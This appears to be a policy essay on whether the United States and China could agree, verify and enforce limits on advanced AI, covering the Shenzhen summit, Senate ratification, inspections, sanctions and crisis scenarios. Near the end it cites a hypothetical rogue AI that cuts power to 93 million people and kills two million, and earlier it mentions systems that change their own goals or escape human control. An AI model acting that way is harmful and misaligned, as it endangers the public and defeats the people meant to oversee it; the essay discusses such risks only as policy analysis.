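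Trump has said that AI is "almost completely good", though some bad elements need watching, VOA reported. Objections in China are more to slowing AI down than to making it safe. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Chinese experts rejected the calls for a slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI had published on November 30, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. He said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with interests at stake.

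Some in China suspect that American laboratories use safety to control how the technology develops, or to obtain Chinese secrets. They can cite American policy as evidence. A China Daily editorial complained in November that Washington urges cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened chip rules three days before the presidents met. Amodei wants to slow down without letting authoritarian states get ahead, while Dodge and Hochberg fear that a treaty would let China catch up. Influential people in each country therefore expect restraint to help the other.

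The companies' position falls well short of a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI want development to go more slowly or within limits, and Amodei rejects a halt. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people would struggle to control a superintelligence far more capable than they are. VOA reports that he asked researchers to depart from the "default path", but he did not ask for a ban in the passages it quotes. A company that supports slowing down has an obvious interest in rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can, though its leaders may still be sincere about the danger.

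American voters seem more willing than their government to restrict AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if this slowed development. In a poll that year by the pro-ban Future of Life Institute, 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Koonin argues that the public objects more to how people use AI, for example in hiring and policing, than to America staying ahead. The second poll suggests that many people would also restrict development, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so. Neither survey shows how people would vote if a treaty closed the data center where they worked or put Chinese inspectors in it.

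The US Senate is another obstacle. Two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. New START got 71 votes. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

Any bill to ban superintelligence that hasn't passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will have to start again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants a ban and an urgent pause, and says neither can wait until 2027. So far, Congress has made more progress on tracking chips sent abroad than on limiting what American companies do with their own chips.

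### Would they let inspectors in?

The Shenzhen summit produced one commitment that sounds specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this commitment. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi only on keeping AI under human control and preventing security risks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the agreement with a 2024 promise by Joe Biden and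 Xi to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

Promises like these are useful, but they resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than New START. It is hard to imagine how one country could check whether a person really made a decision inside the other's command center, so the presidents may have chosen a subject where nobody expected inspections.

The United States doesn't yet inspect its own laboratories the way a treaty would require. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with government evaluators, and Koonin notes that it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. An American president who can't order an inspection of an American company would have trouble offering one to Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the American process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete",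 and says China has many agencies with a stake in AI but none clearly in charge of evaluating its most advanced systems. It expects a loose set of arrangements, rather than a single treaty, to emerge over at least one to two years.

Chow reports that former American officials support the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it is also Beijing's best reason to stay away, and it illustrates the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

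Some Americans who favor talks with China would rather avoid verification altogether. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continued dialogue but opposes binding commitments and "verifiable metrics". It compares the talks to the Cold War hotline, which it values for crisis communication rather than for producing treaties. The Center for American Progress wanted the September meeting to address the risk of losing control of AI, but told readers not to expect a treaty. In a November 24 article in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared rule on this could give both governments practice in checking their own companies before either has to inspect the other's.

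### Would they punish a violator?

Countries' readiness to punish a defector is the hardest part to judge, because no AI agreement exists for anyone to break. The United States has bombed Iran twice over its nuclear programme, which shows that it will use force against a weaker country but is little evidence of what it would do to China.

The United States already restricts China's access to chips without a treaty, which shows that it will accept some cost to slow a rival. But in 2025 China answered American trade pressure by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many American factories need, and the two governments settled for a truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says that China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is developing its own. As it succeeds, the threat to withhold American chips becomes less effective.

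Punishing cheats also requires governments to keep talking about AI when they are quarrelling about something else. American diplomats complain that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it too. If inspectors had to leave during every crisis, they would be absent when a government was most tempted to cheat.

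### What evidence could settle the argument?

The three positions predict different things, and some of the predictions can be tested.

| Event | If only will is missing | If no treaty can work | If will and verification depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team hides a large AI cluster and others search for it | Searchers usually find it | Searchers usually fail | The result depends on how much access the hosts allow |
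| Engineers build monitors that reveal few secrets | Governments are no keener on a treaty | A hostile state soon defeats the monitors | Governments offer more access and demand less |
| A disaster frightens both presidents | They agree on a full ban and enforce it | They agree on a ban and somebody cheats undetected | They agree only on what they can already check |

The test in the top row would take far fewer resources than a negotiation. The history of the nuclear test ban fits the first answer in the second row, since monitoring improved over two decades but the Senate did not hold a second vote.

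For now, the first obstacle is a lack of political will. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were four inspections a year apart in their talks on a nuclear test ban. Today, neither Washington nor Beijing has asked for a limit on AI that would require inspections. If they changed their minds, they would quickly run into technical gaps, especially in finding hidden chips and controlling research done by running existing models. Both governments could fund work on those gaps before either wants a treaty.

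### Could a disaster supply the will?

Jeremie Harris imagines a rogue AI cutting power to 93 million people for a month and killing two million of them. He expects Trump and Xi to meet afterwards and agree that both countries must stop. Geopolitechs also argues that shocks have often moved governments more than debate has, citing the Cuban missile crisis.

The superpowers came close to nuclear war in October 1962 and signed a test ban in August 1963. But the ban covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. Fear of war had made them willing to sign a treaty, but they still couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests.

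An AI disaster might have a similar effect. The more optimistic estimate for building reliable data center monitors is five years, but frightened leaders might want a deal within weeks. They would have to use existing tools. They could switch off the largest clusters, post inspectors at data centers, stop deliveries of new chips and reward informers. These measures might hold for months, but pressure to turn the machines back on would grow as people missed them and the fear faded. If engineers had tested better monitors by then, governments could restart some of the chips without giving up the ban.

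A disaster could also push the two countries apart. If an AI attacked a power grid, it might look like a weapon sent by the other side. That is a good reason to have the incident channel working beforehand. Each government might also conclude that it needed stronger AI for defense. Bessent has already drawn that conclusion from smaller incidents, arguing that America's technological lead is its best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. And if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a useful warning may never come, because the first disaster big enough to change both presidents' minds might also be impossible to stop.
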